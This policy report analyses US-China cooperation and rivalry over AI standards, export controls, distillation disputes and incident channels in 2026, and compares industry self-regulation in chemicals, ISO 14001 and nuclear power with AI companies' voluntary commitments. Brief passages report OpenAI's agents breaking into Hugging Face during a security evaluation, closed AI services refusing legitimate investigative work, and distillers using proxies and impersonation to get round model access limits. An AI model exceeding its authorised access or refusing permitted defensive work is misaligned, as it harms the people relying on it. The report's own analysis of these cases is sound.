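The Agentic AI Foundation hosts MCP. Its governing board, chaired by David Nalley of Amazon's cloud business (Techzine), manages money and membership and chooses new projects. MCP's maintainers decide what goes into the protocol, and Anthropic's engineers led that group when the company handed MCP over. The Gold dues that Huawei, Lenovo, Alibaba and Ant pay therefore don't buy them a vote on MCP's text, but their engineers can propose changes in public for free.

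The Agentic AI Foundation says this neutral arrangement led to MCP Apps, the protocol's first official extension, which lets tools show interactive screens inside an assistant. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are fierce competitors but both American, worked on it together and released it in January 2026. The closest Chinese counterpart so far is OpenSandbox, which Alibaba contributed as its own project.

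Huawei's membership also raises the question 5G engineers faced in 2019, whether US export rules allow Americans to work with the company on standards. The Linux Foundation's guidance, *The EAR and “Standards-Related Activities”*, explains the 2024 conditions to its projects. MCP should meet them easily because its text is public and it mostly involves ordinary software. It is less clear whether they would cover an American maintainer who privately helped Huawei connect an unreleased product.

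Neither protocol establishes who an agent is acting for. If an agent asks a bank to move money, the bank needs to know which company runs the agent, which customer sent it and what that customer allowed it to do. An American agent and a Chinese bank would need credentials that both could verify. Debora Comparin, co-chair of the ITU's Initiative on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI, went to a conference in Wuzhen in November 2026 to find out what Chinese developers were building. She told Global Times that Chinese and American firms could work with European partners on protocols and safeguards for agents.

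This is still at an early stage. An initiative can bring people and proposals together, but the ITU's standards are its recommendations, which must go through its formal process. The ITU is also a difficult place for the subject because Western critics saw Huawei's earlier proposal there for a "New IP" internet protocol as an attempt to give governments more control of the internet. A scheme to identify humans as well as agents could easily arouse the same suspicion. American companies would probably prefer to settle agent identity in the Linux Foundation, where governments have no vote.

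### When cooperation survived politics

American and Chinese firms kept working together on 5G, AI management and agent protocols while relations between their governments got worse. The history of US export rules suggests they did so because their products had to work with everyone else's, and withdrawing would have hurt any firm that did it. The US government wanted to hold Huawei back, but it loosened the rules for standards work in 2020, 2022 and 2024 because keeping Americans out of standards meetings would have left 5G to others.

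WAPI doesn't fit this explanation well. It was a standard for connecting devices, where firms should have had the strongest reason to agree, yet the two sides fought over it for three years. The Chinese government had weakened that reason by promising its firms a large home market that foreigners could enter only on Chinese terms. A firm with a protected market loses much less when its products don't work with everyone else's.

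The requirement can't fully explain WAPI's defeat, since China dropped it in 2004 and WAPI still lost in 2006. By then its secret algorithm was a serious handicap, and so was competition from 802.11i, which the IEEE told voters more than 200 million devices could already use. An open WAPI might have lost too, but Chinese and American engineers would have had a much better chance of merging it with 802.11i. The later standards efforts that succeeded all had public texts. After 2004, Chinese officials promised to let more foreign companies into their standards work, and Beijing has since encouraged its firms to lead international standards rather than replace them.

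The roles have partly reversed with 6G. Dabbar says the countries in the American initiative account for more than 56 percent of the world economy, a much bigger protected market than China had in 2003. The 5G record is a good guide to what will happen if these countries only coordinate their positions inside 3GPP, but WAPI is a better one if they write separate equipment standards that Chinese firms can't help to draft. AI could follow the WAPI pattern if either government made its own agent protocol a condition of sale.

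None of these standards required a company to delay a product or give up a capability. They are therefore good evidence about cooperation on formats and published security methods, but almost none about whether companies would accept such limits. Wi-Fi shows that a security rule can spread quickly when it is part of a connection standard. Similarly, if banks' servers refused requests from AI agents without valid signatures, developers in both countries would add signatures within months.

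## How much room do the two governments leave for cooperation in 2026?

American and Chinese developers can add the same signatures to their agents only while their governments let them serve the same customers. In the autumn of 2026, Washington restricted Chinese AI companies in several ways and, in the same weeks, opened formal talks with Beijing on AI risk.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping discuss an AI dialogue in Beijing but don't formalise it |
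| July | China launches the World AI Cooperation Organization |
| 8 September | Three US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of copying American models |
| 20 September | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng meet in New York, and the US proposes alerts for AI incidents |
| 25–26 September | Both governments announce an AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| 27 October | A US notice sets out an order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies |
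| 15 November | Ten countries sign the San Francisco Declaration |
| 16 November | The US Commerce Department releases a rule on remote access to AI chips |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| 20 November | Two House committee chairs publish a report against Chinese open-weight models |

### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model thousands of hard questions, ideally ones that make it show its reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer doesn't need access to the stronger model's parameters. Labs often do this with their own models, without objection.

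On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission and on a huge scale. Their joint notice, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name). The agencies say the six took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

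American labs restrict access from China. The agencies describe a grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", that gets around these restrictions by hiding where a request comes from. Teams also shared premium subscriptions, and their software switched to another route when an American company blocked the one in use. MiniMax allegedly tried to convince Anthropic's coding tool that it was a MiniMax product.

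The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work, which is harder to show than the copying itself. Five billion tokens would cost only $100,000 at Claude Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million. That is also little text next to the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model in the poisoning experiment described earlier. Worked answers from a strong model are worth far more per token than web pages, so the claim could still be true, but the volume alone can't prove it.

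The advisory's timeline also conflicts with the models' release dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The claim may be true of the updated models DeepSeek released later that year, but agencies that accuse companies by name should have got the dates right.

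China called the accusation "groundless", Lim and Kok reported. American developers have done some of the same to each other. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American*.

The dispute makes joint testing harder. The agencies want American companies to look for unusual prompts and heavy use by new accounts, and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. A Shanghai laboratory that wanted to grade an American model with the testing method that Ant's staff wrote would have to send at least a thousand hostile prompts, probably from a new account and through a proxy. This would break the company's terms of use and look to the company very much like distillation. If the company then altered its answers,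 the grade would be worthless.

The labs' own restrictions have also become broader. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to any company more than half owned by firms from China or other countries it doesn't serve, wherever that company operates. The ban would therefore cover a Chinese firm's majority-owned subsidiary in Singapore.

### Chinese models in American products

While the agencies were accusing Chinese developers, American companies were buying from them. The agencies allege that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of 2026. In October Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, put Z.AI's GLM-5.3 on its cloud service. Amazon evidently didn't see the accusation as a reason to wait, though none of this shows that GLM-5.3 contains anything taken from an American model.

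An earlier model from the same company, GLM 5.2, helped Hugging Face investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, which happened in July during a security evaluation. Hugging Face ran the model on its own servers to analyse more than 17,000 of the agents' actions. Closed AI services had refused parts of the work because their safeguards couldn't tell an investigation from an attack, according to an account by Nvidia in Tech Wire Asia (2026). Hugging Face, an American company, depended on a Chinese model for its defence, and could use it this way only because it had the model's parameters.

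The Department of Homeland Security's order against DeepSeek binds only civilian agencies, so Microsoft can still sell R1 to private customers. The department cited supply-chain and data security risks, according to a Global Times report on an Energy Department notice dated 27 October.

Two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives want to go further and bar Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Their report of 20 November names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as adopters, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs think companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good, and warn that removing them later would take years. In July, The New York Times reported that officials were discussing a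 milder approach, in which they might judge Chinese open models one at a time.

A ban on Chinese models in federal contract work would be hard to enforce without a bill of materials. A contractor's product may run on a model that an American startup fine-tuned from a Chinese one, and only a record of the models it was built from would reveal this. The ban would therefore increase demand for the kind of document specified in the 2024 supply-chain standard. It would also give Chinese developers less reason to supply one, because disclosing a model's origin would lose them the sale.

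### The San Francisco Declaration and the chip rule

According to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, part of the Pax Silica initiative: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They agreed to set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission expected to sign a week later.

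Most of the declaration concerns the hardware supply chain, along with ports, power and networks. But VOA (2026) reports that the declaration's definition of sensitive technology also includes software and knowledge, and that the signatories will work together against theft and smuggling. If the security working group took up software, it would write rules for the AI supply chain without Chinese developers, even though companies in its member countries use their models. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to "closed, exclusive groupings" and to dividing countries along ideological lines.

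A day after the signing, the Commerce Department's BIS released its rule on remote access, which is meant to stop Chinese companies that can't import advanced chips from renting them in other countries' data centres. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese-headquartered company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to linked data centres together and to access through intermediaries. One of Nvidia's H200 chips counts for about 15,800 units, so a Chinese company could rent roughly 760 of them from one operator before the rule applied, which is enough to be useful to a university but far too few to train a leading model.

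The rule can also cover chips already installed if a data centre later starts renting them out in this way. Some US partners face new restrictions as well. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the declaration on 15 November and became subject to new licence requirements the next day, with exceptions for certain American-related or pre-approved buyers. Israeli chip designers can't qualify for one of the rule's two approved categories, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

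The rule covers advanced chips and the software and technology tied to them, so it doesn't restrict the low-level material that American engineers may share in standards work. Its effect on standards will probably be indirect. A Chinese developer that loses its rented American chips has to switch to chips from Huawei or another domestic maker, and its engineers then write for different software. As the two industries share fewer components, they have less reason to check them together.

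China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to talk about AI, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials.

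The 2026 dialogue has a firmer written basis. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet of 25 September and the Chinese State Council's text of the following day. In almost the same words, both announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and says the leaders agreed to use that term, while the Chinese text calls it AI. This difference suggests that the two governments will need time to agree on what counts as an "incident".

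Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, raised that problem in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. If it covers stolen models, Washington could use the channel to complain about distillation every week.

The strongest argument for a channel comes from cases like the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had attacked a Chinese power company instead, Beijing would have seen a coordinated intrusion from American computers and could easily have taken it for an attack by the US government. A call explaining that a test had gone wrong might have prevented retaliation, if officials believed it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that a channel doesn't require strategic trust, only an admission that both sides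 are vulnerable. The record of earlier hotlines is less encouraging. In 1999, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

A government can warn the other side only about what it knows, and companies usually know first. In July, OpenAI's and Hugging Face's own security teams noticed the intrusion. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, is among those who doubt that governments will use the channel well, and its lack of private-sector involvement is an obvious gap. Joint standards could help here. A common format for incident reports, covering which system acted, when it started, what it reached and whether it is still running, would let a company in San Francisco produce a report that officials in Beijing could read within the hour.

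By mid-November the channel wasn't working yet. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be closer to standards work. NIST's risk framework and even Ant's flawed testing method would be reasonable places to start, because engineers from both countries have already worked with them.

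It is less clear that the talks would include the right people. The first session took place under the two countries' trade consultations, which Bessent and He lead. Trade officials meet often, which is an advantage, but they don't test models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that leaders' support will produce only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies on each side can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up. Either government might also suspend the AI talks to gain leverage over tariffs. The Treasury, which leads the dialogue for Washington, also wrote the chip rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

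### What Shenzhen settled

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in any military decision made with AI, and that AI shouldn't be autonomous in "major military actions". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". He had also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but none that would destroy trillions of dollars of value, as Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*.

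The Chinese account is more general. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks so that the technology always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's official summary doesn't mention chips, and the White House hadn't released its own summary when reporters compared the two accounts.

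The military pledge may matter a good deal if both armed forces act on it. But Bessent didn't define a major military action, and in September the Pentagon had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones. The pledge also doesn't apply to commercial models. The public accounts discuss the safety of those models in general terms and don't show whether officials exchanged any test methods.

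Neither leader has ruled out further cooperation. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks, but Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

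### China's own institutions

China has been building organisations in which it doesn't need American agreement. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), the World AI Cooperation Organization started in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Beijing presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI that a few American companies would otherwise dominate. Asia Times (2026) counts 28 partner nations, mostly in the Global South, probably because it leaves out China.

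The new organisation could eventually write or endorse standards. If a government such as Pakistan's or Indonesia's adopted them, it would influence which models its banks could buy, as it might by adopting an ISO standard. So far the organisation seems to be mainly a diplomatic project. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". The remark was aimed at American chip controls, and perhaps at any safety rules that only a few rich companies could meet.

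Two Chinese industry alliances formed in July 2025. The Model-Chip Ecosystem Innovation Alliance includes the chipmakers Huawei, Biren, Enflame and Moore Threads, and model developers such as StepFun. An AI committee under Shanghai's chamber of commerce promotes the use of AI in industry, and its members include MiniMax and SenseTime. In *China forms AI alliances to cut U.S. tech reliance*, Tom's Hardware expects the Model-Chip alliance to work on common interfaces, so that a developer could write a model once and run it on any Chinese chip.

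That is ordinary interoperability work, and it would solve a problem, since the Chinese chips use incompatible designs. It would become a problem like WAPI only if the alliance kept the interfaces closed to foreigners or Beijing made them a condition of sale. If the alliance published the interfaces, American developers could support Chinese chips as easily as they now support Nvidia's.

### Who belongs to which club

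American companies also have their own groups. The Frontier Model Forum works on the safety of the most advanced models, the Coalition for Secure AI covers security, and the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia formed in July 2026, builds open security tools. The table lists the companies named at each group's founding, plus two that joined the Forum early, so newer members may be missing.

| Group | Companies named | Chinese companies |
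|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI; Amazon and Meta from 2024 | None |
| Coalition for Secure AI (2024) | Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Chainguard, Cisco, Cohere, GenLab, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, PayPal, Wiz | None |
| Open Secure AI Alliance (2026) | Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM, Red Hat, Dell, HPE and Cisco; the AI companies SpaceXAI and Hugging Face; the security firms Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare; SAP, Salesforce and ServiceNow; Siemens and SK Telecom; the Linux Foundation | None |
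| Model-Chip Ecosystem Innovation Alliance (2025) | Huawei, Biren, Enflame, Moore Threads, StepFun | All |
| Agentic AI Foundation (2025) | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, later joined by Huawei, Lenovo, Alibaba and Ant | Four named |

Axios' *Tech industry teams up to set AI security standards* lists the founders of the Coalition for Secure AI, and Tech Wire Asia lists the first partners of the Open Secure AI Alliance. The second list is more striking because Nvidia's alliance welcomed European and Korean firms but started without a single Chinese company. Yet Nvidia used Hugging Face's defence as an argument for open models, and the model in that defence was Chinese.

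Chinese engineers can read the documents these groups publish but don't help to write them. This doesn't show that the groups turned anyone away. The coalition said in 2024 that it was accepting new members, and Chinese companies may not have applied. An American company's lawyers would also have advised caution about a private group that shares unpublished security flaws with a firm on the Entity List.

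The exception is the Agentic AI Foundation, where the work consists of public code and specifications. It may also take on work in agent security. Nvidia's group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, is working on verifiable identities for agents, and its partners include the Linux Foundation, which hosts the Agentic AI Foundation. An identity scheme that the alliance drafted alone could reach Huawei and Alibaba through the two foundations, though probably after the main decisions had been made.

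### Can American rivals agree on safety?

On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. He saw no need for an antitrust waiver. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that US antitrust regulators were meanwhile signalling scepticism about exempting AI companies.

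The two positions are compatible if the labs only share information. American law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and most agreements to limit output, as automatically illegal. They judge others, including most standard-setting, by weighing benefits against harm to competition. Three labs that agree on how to test whether a model helps hackers are probably not breaking the law. If they agreed not to release new models before June, a court might treat that as limiting output, whatever their reasons.

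A 2004 law gives standards bodies some protection in antitrust suits. Courts must weigh the effects of their standards work, and a body that notifies the authorities pays ordinary rather than triple damages if it loses. The law doesn't protect the companies that take part, so a lab can't remove its own risk by moving the conversation into a standards body. A company can still slow down by itself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that his company had slowed down before and would do so again. This raises no antitrust problem because no other company has agreed to anything, but it also leaves rivals free to go ahead.

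In the distillation advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI urged model developers, cloud platforms and resellers to share intelligence about suspicious accounts. This official encouragement doesn't extend to sharing safety test results, though it would be strange for Washington to punish rivals for that while encouraging them to cooperate against Chinese distillers.

Chinese participation would make a restraint agreement more useful but legally riskier. If only the three American labs delayed a release, customers could turn to Moonshot or DeepSeek, which would limit the harm to competition but also defeat the purpose of the delay. If the Chinese labs joined, customers would lose that alternative and the agreement would look more like a cartel. Each lab would therefore want both governments to order or expressly permit the delay, and neither has done so.

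### The case each government makes

Bessent has stated the American position most often. In June he said America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

The best version of this argument is about safety as well as power. A leader with a year's advantage can spend an extra month testing a model and still be first, but one with a two-week lead cannot. Distillation lets rivals shorten the lead cheaply, and they can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. On this view, chip controls and blocked accounts protect the lead that gives developers time to be careful. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down, also believes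 that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger".

An American lead in AI makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. In September Trump gave that lead as his reason for not wanting new guardrails, and told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Bessent also overstated the threat when he said that any AI-based attack "comes from" Chinese models, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's.

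Beijing argues that American safety measures are designed to preserve the American lead over China. The chip rule depends on where a company has its headquarters, so a Chinese firm that wants to screen for cancer drugs faces the same limit as a military supplier. This is practical because an exporter can check who owns a customer much more easily than what the customer computes. But it means a Chinese company can't gain access by behaving well or meeting a standard. If access can vanish within a week, building domestic chips is sensible even for a firm with no political loyalties, and a request to slow down sounds like a request to stay behind. China's open-weight models, meanwhile, are available to anyone, including American defenders.

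China's position has problems too. The government opposes exclusive groupings but runs some of its own, and its chatbot standard limits how far companies may rely on foreign training data. Developers can't withdraw an open-weight model once attackers have downloaded it. Xi's insistence on human control hasn't come with any published limit on what Chinese developers may build.

Both governments could accept a shared format for incident reports or model signatures, because it wouldn't change who has the better model. A joint commitment to test longer before release would directly affect who leads, so Washington would worry that Chinese companies were secretly using the time to catch up, and Beijing would worry that the delay would keep its companies in second place.

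## Have rules written by an industry restrained its risks?

Chemical makers and nuclear operators wrote rules to restrain themselves long before AI companies did, and researchers have studied how well those rules worked. The chemical industry's programme did not make its members pollute less. An environmental standard with outside audits probably helped factories obey the law, and the reactor operators' institute seems to have made plants safer, though that is hard to prove. AI companies' promises so far look more like the chemical industry's programme than the other two.

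### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster hurt American chemical companies that had nothing to do with it, because most of the public didn't distinguish between chemical companies. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a programme with six codes and more than 100 management practices, and made it a condition of membership.

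*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how little the codes demanded. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but no particular amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a member for falling short.

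King and Lenox tested the programme with the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database of the toxic chemicals that American factories emit. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and calculated whether each plant emitted more or less than expected for its size and line of business.

Dirtier companies were more likely to join the programme, as were larger and better-known ones. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. They therefore claim only that the programme didn't help, not that it made members worse. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise its progress even though companies outside the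 programme did at least as well.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), a later study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, estimated that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year, so members lost the equivalent of more than three years' progress. Companies choose whether to join, which can distort a simple comparison, so the study used factors that influence membership but shouldn't directly affect a plant's pollution, such as whether its owner belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

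King and Lenox explain that when good and bad companies display the same badge for signing an industry promise, outsiders find it harder to tell them apart. A company under pressure could therefore sign, see the pressure ease and then make less effort.

The rules may have reduced accidents, though. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) cites research that found fewer accidents among members than non-members between 1988 and 2001. An explosion injures a company's own workers and destroys its own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Shared safety advice is therefore useful to a company even without enforcement, like the advice to check shared software components in the games described earlier. The benefit doesn't seem to have lasted. In their own data for 1995 to 2010, Li and colleagues found no significant reduction, perhaps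 because other companies had caught up.

### What outside auditors changed

Outside checks were the obvious remedy. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, phoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about their policies, which the programme required them to make public. According to Li and colleagues, 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those, or about 19 plants, answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated their survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the required information.

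From 2005, the association required members to be certified by an independent auditor every three years. Li and colleagues compared accidents at 1,460 plants before and after the change and found no significant effect. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, made the same comparison for emissions at 821 plants and also found no significant effect. The auditors certified management practices, and a plant can have excellent practices while aiming for a very modest target.

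Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, found more encouraging results for ISO 14001, an environmental counterpart of the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. Under the standard, a factory reviews its environmental practices, writes a plan, assigns responsibilities, and normally has an outside auditor check all this. The initial cost of certification ranged from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per factory. Of the 3,709 American factories in the study, 151 were certified by the end of 2001. Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification reduced the share of time a factory spent in breach of clean-air rules by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

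The size of that effect is quite uncertain. Certified factories were in breach 11.4 percent of the time and the others about 12.5 percent, a gap of about one point. Most of the estimated effect comes from a statistical correction for the kind of factory that seeks certification. The correction relies partly on the assumption that a factory's emissions affect its compliance only by influencing whether it joins. That is debatable, because a factory with more pollution to control has more ways to break its permit. The standard error also implies a range of about 1 to 14 points for the effect. Still, the result held up in several other statistical models, and Prakash and Potoski later found in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* that members also polluted less on average.

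Managers and regulators repeatedly told Potoski and Prakash that the outside audit discouraged companies from shirking. But audits had no measurable effect on Responsible Care, so they can't be the whole explanation. The ISO 14001 study measured whether factories obeyed laws that government inspectors already enforced, and factories that received more inspections were more likely to seek a certificate. The standard helped companies follow rules that already carried penalties, and Potoski and Prakash don't claim it would work as well if those rules were weaker.

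### Why reactor operators policed each other

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) treats INPO as a surprising success of self-regulation. INPO inspects each plant and gives it a confidential numerical grade. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, attributes its influence partly to chief executives taking part in the inspection debriefings and to insurance rates.

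The title of Rees's book, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the incentive. After Three Mile Island, operators could see that one company's accident threatened everyone's business. Federal law also requires all reactor owners to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the government regulator, calls this a "suicide pact" and thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

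INPO also had a powerful regulator behind it. King and Lenox cite Rees's description of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice showed the NRC an assessment it had made of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. There were few operators, and government regulation limited competition between them, so a company that spent an extra month on repairs didn't lose its customers to a rival.

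The evidence that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) reduced risk is weaker than its reputation suggests. There are no similar American plants outside INPO to compare, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also changed its rules after Three Mile Island. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) notes that reactors ran about 60 percent of the time a year after the accident and more than 90 percent in the three years before the article. These figures measure reliability rather than safety, although a plant that rarely breaks down is probably better run.

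Lochbaum (2008), a critic of the industry's safety record, points out that INPO's standards are stricter than the government's, so a plant that breaks government rules must already have fallen below INPO's. If INPO enforced its standards well, it would correct the plant first. Yet the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had a near miss, and both it and the D. C. Cook plant in Michigan were out of service for more than a year. The objection is fair, but outsiders see INPO's failures much more easily than the problems it fixes in private.

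| | Responsible Care | ISO 14001 | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The company itself, then outside auditors from 2005 | Usually an outside auditor | INPO's own inspectors |
| Cost of falling short | Almost none in practice | Loss of the certificate | Bad grade, dearer insurance, possible referral to the regulator |
| State regulator | Enforces pollution and safety laws, but not the codes | Enforces the laws that the standard helps factories obey | Can close a plant |
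| Members suffer from each other's failures | Yes, through the industry's reputation | Only slightly | Yes, through reputation, insurance and regulation |
| Result | No gain on pollution, perhaps fewer accidents early on | Better legal compliance, by an uncertain amount | Probably safer plants, without a comparison group |

The three programmes differ in too many ways to show exactly which condition matters most. Outside audits alone were not enough for Responsible Care, and neither was a shared reputation. King and Lenox observe that a trade association can protect its members' reputation by improving public opinion instead of how the factories operate. They suggest that effective programmes need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and don't compete with it. *Policing pollution*, from Australia's Criminology Research Council, says of Responsible Care that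 most firms may comply voluntarily only if someone forces the minority of free riders to comply too.

### What AI companies did about their promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect the weights (trained parameters) of unreleased models. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple the following July, but no Chinese company took part. The White House didn't set up any way to monitor the commitments.

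In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and checked all 16 companies against them. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

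The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average is somewhat inflated because companies scored 92 percent on labelling AI-made audio and images, though half of them made no such models and many got the points automatically. Without that commitment, the average would be about 47 percent.

The 16 companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, but each met only two of the three indicators. This matters for the AI supply chain because signatures can't reveal tampering that happened before the developer signed.

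A score of zero doesn't prove that a company's security was poor. Wang and colleagues could count only what companies disclosed, and there are good reasons to keep security arrangements private. Some of the 16 companies also mostly don't develop models, so the promise hardly applied to them. But at least one company met each of the three weight-security indicators, which suggests that others could have disclosed more without helping thieves.

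The study also has no measurements from before July 2023, so it can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. The first group of companies averaged 69 percent and those that joined that September averaged 45 percent, but the more careful companies may have signed first. Every company met the indicator for reporting what its models can do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government. As with the chemical codes, companies found it easiest to keep the promises that already served their interests.

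### The Seoul and Chinese commitments

The Chinese developer Zhipu joined many of its American rivals in a set of promises made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define in it the risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below that level.

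In December 2024, Chinese companies including Zhipu and DeepSeek made safety commitments through China's AI industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, and disclose more about their models. These promises resemble the ones American companies made to the White House in 2023. They don't include the commitment companies made in Seoul in 2024 to not develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below set thresholds.

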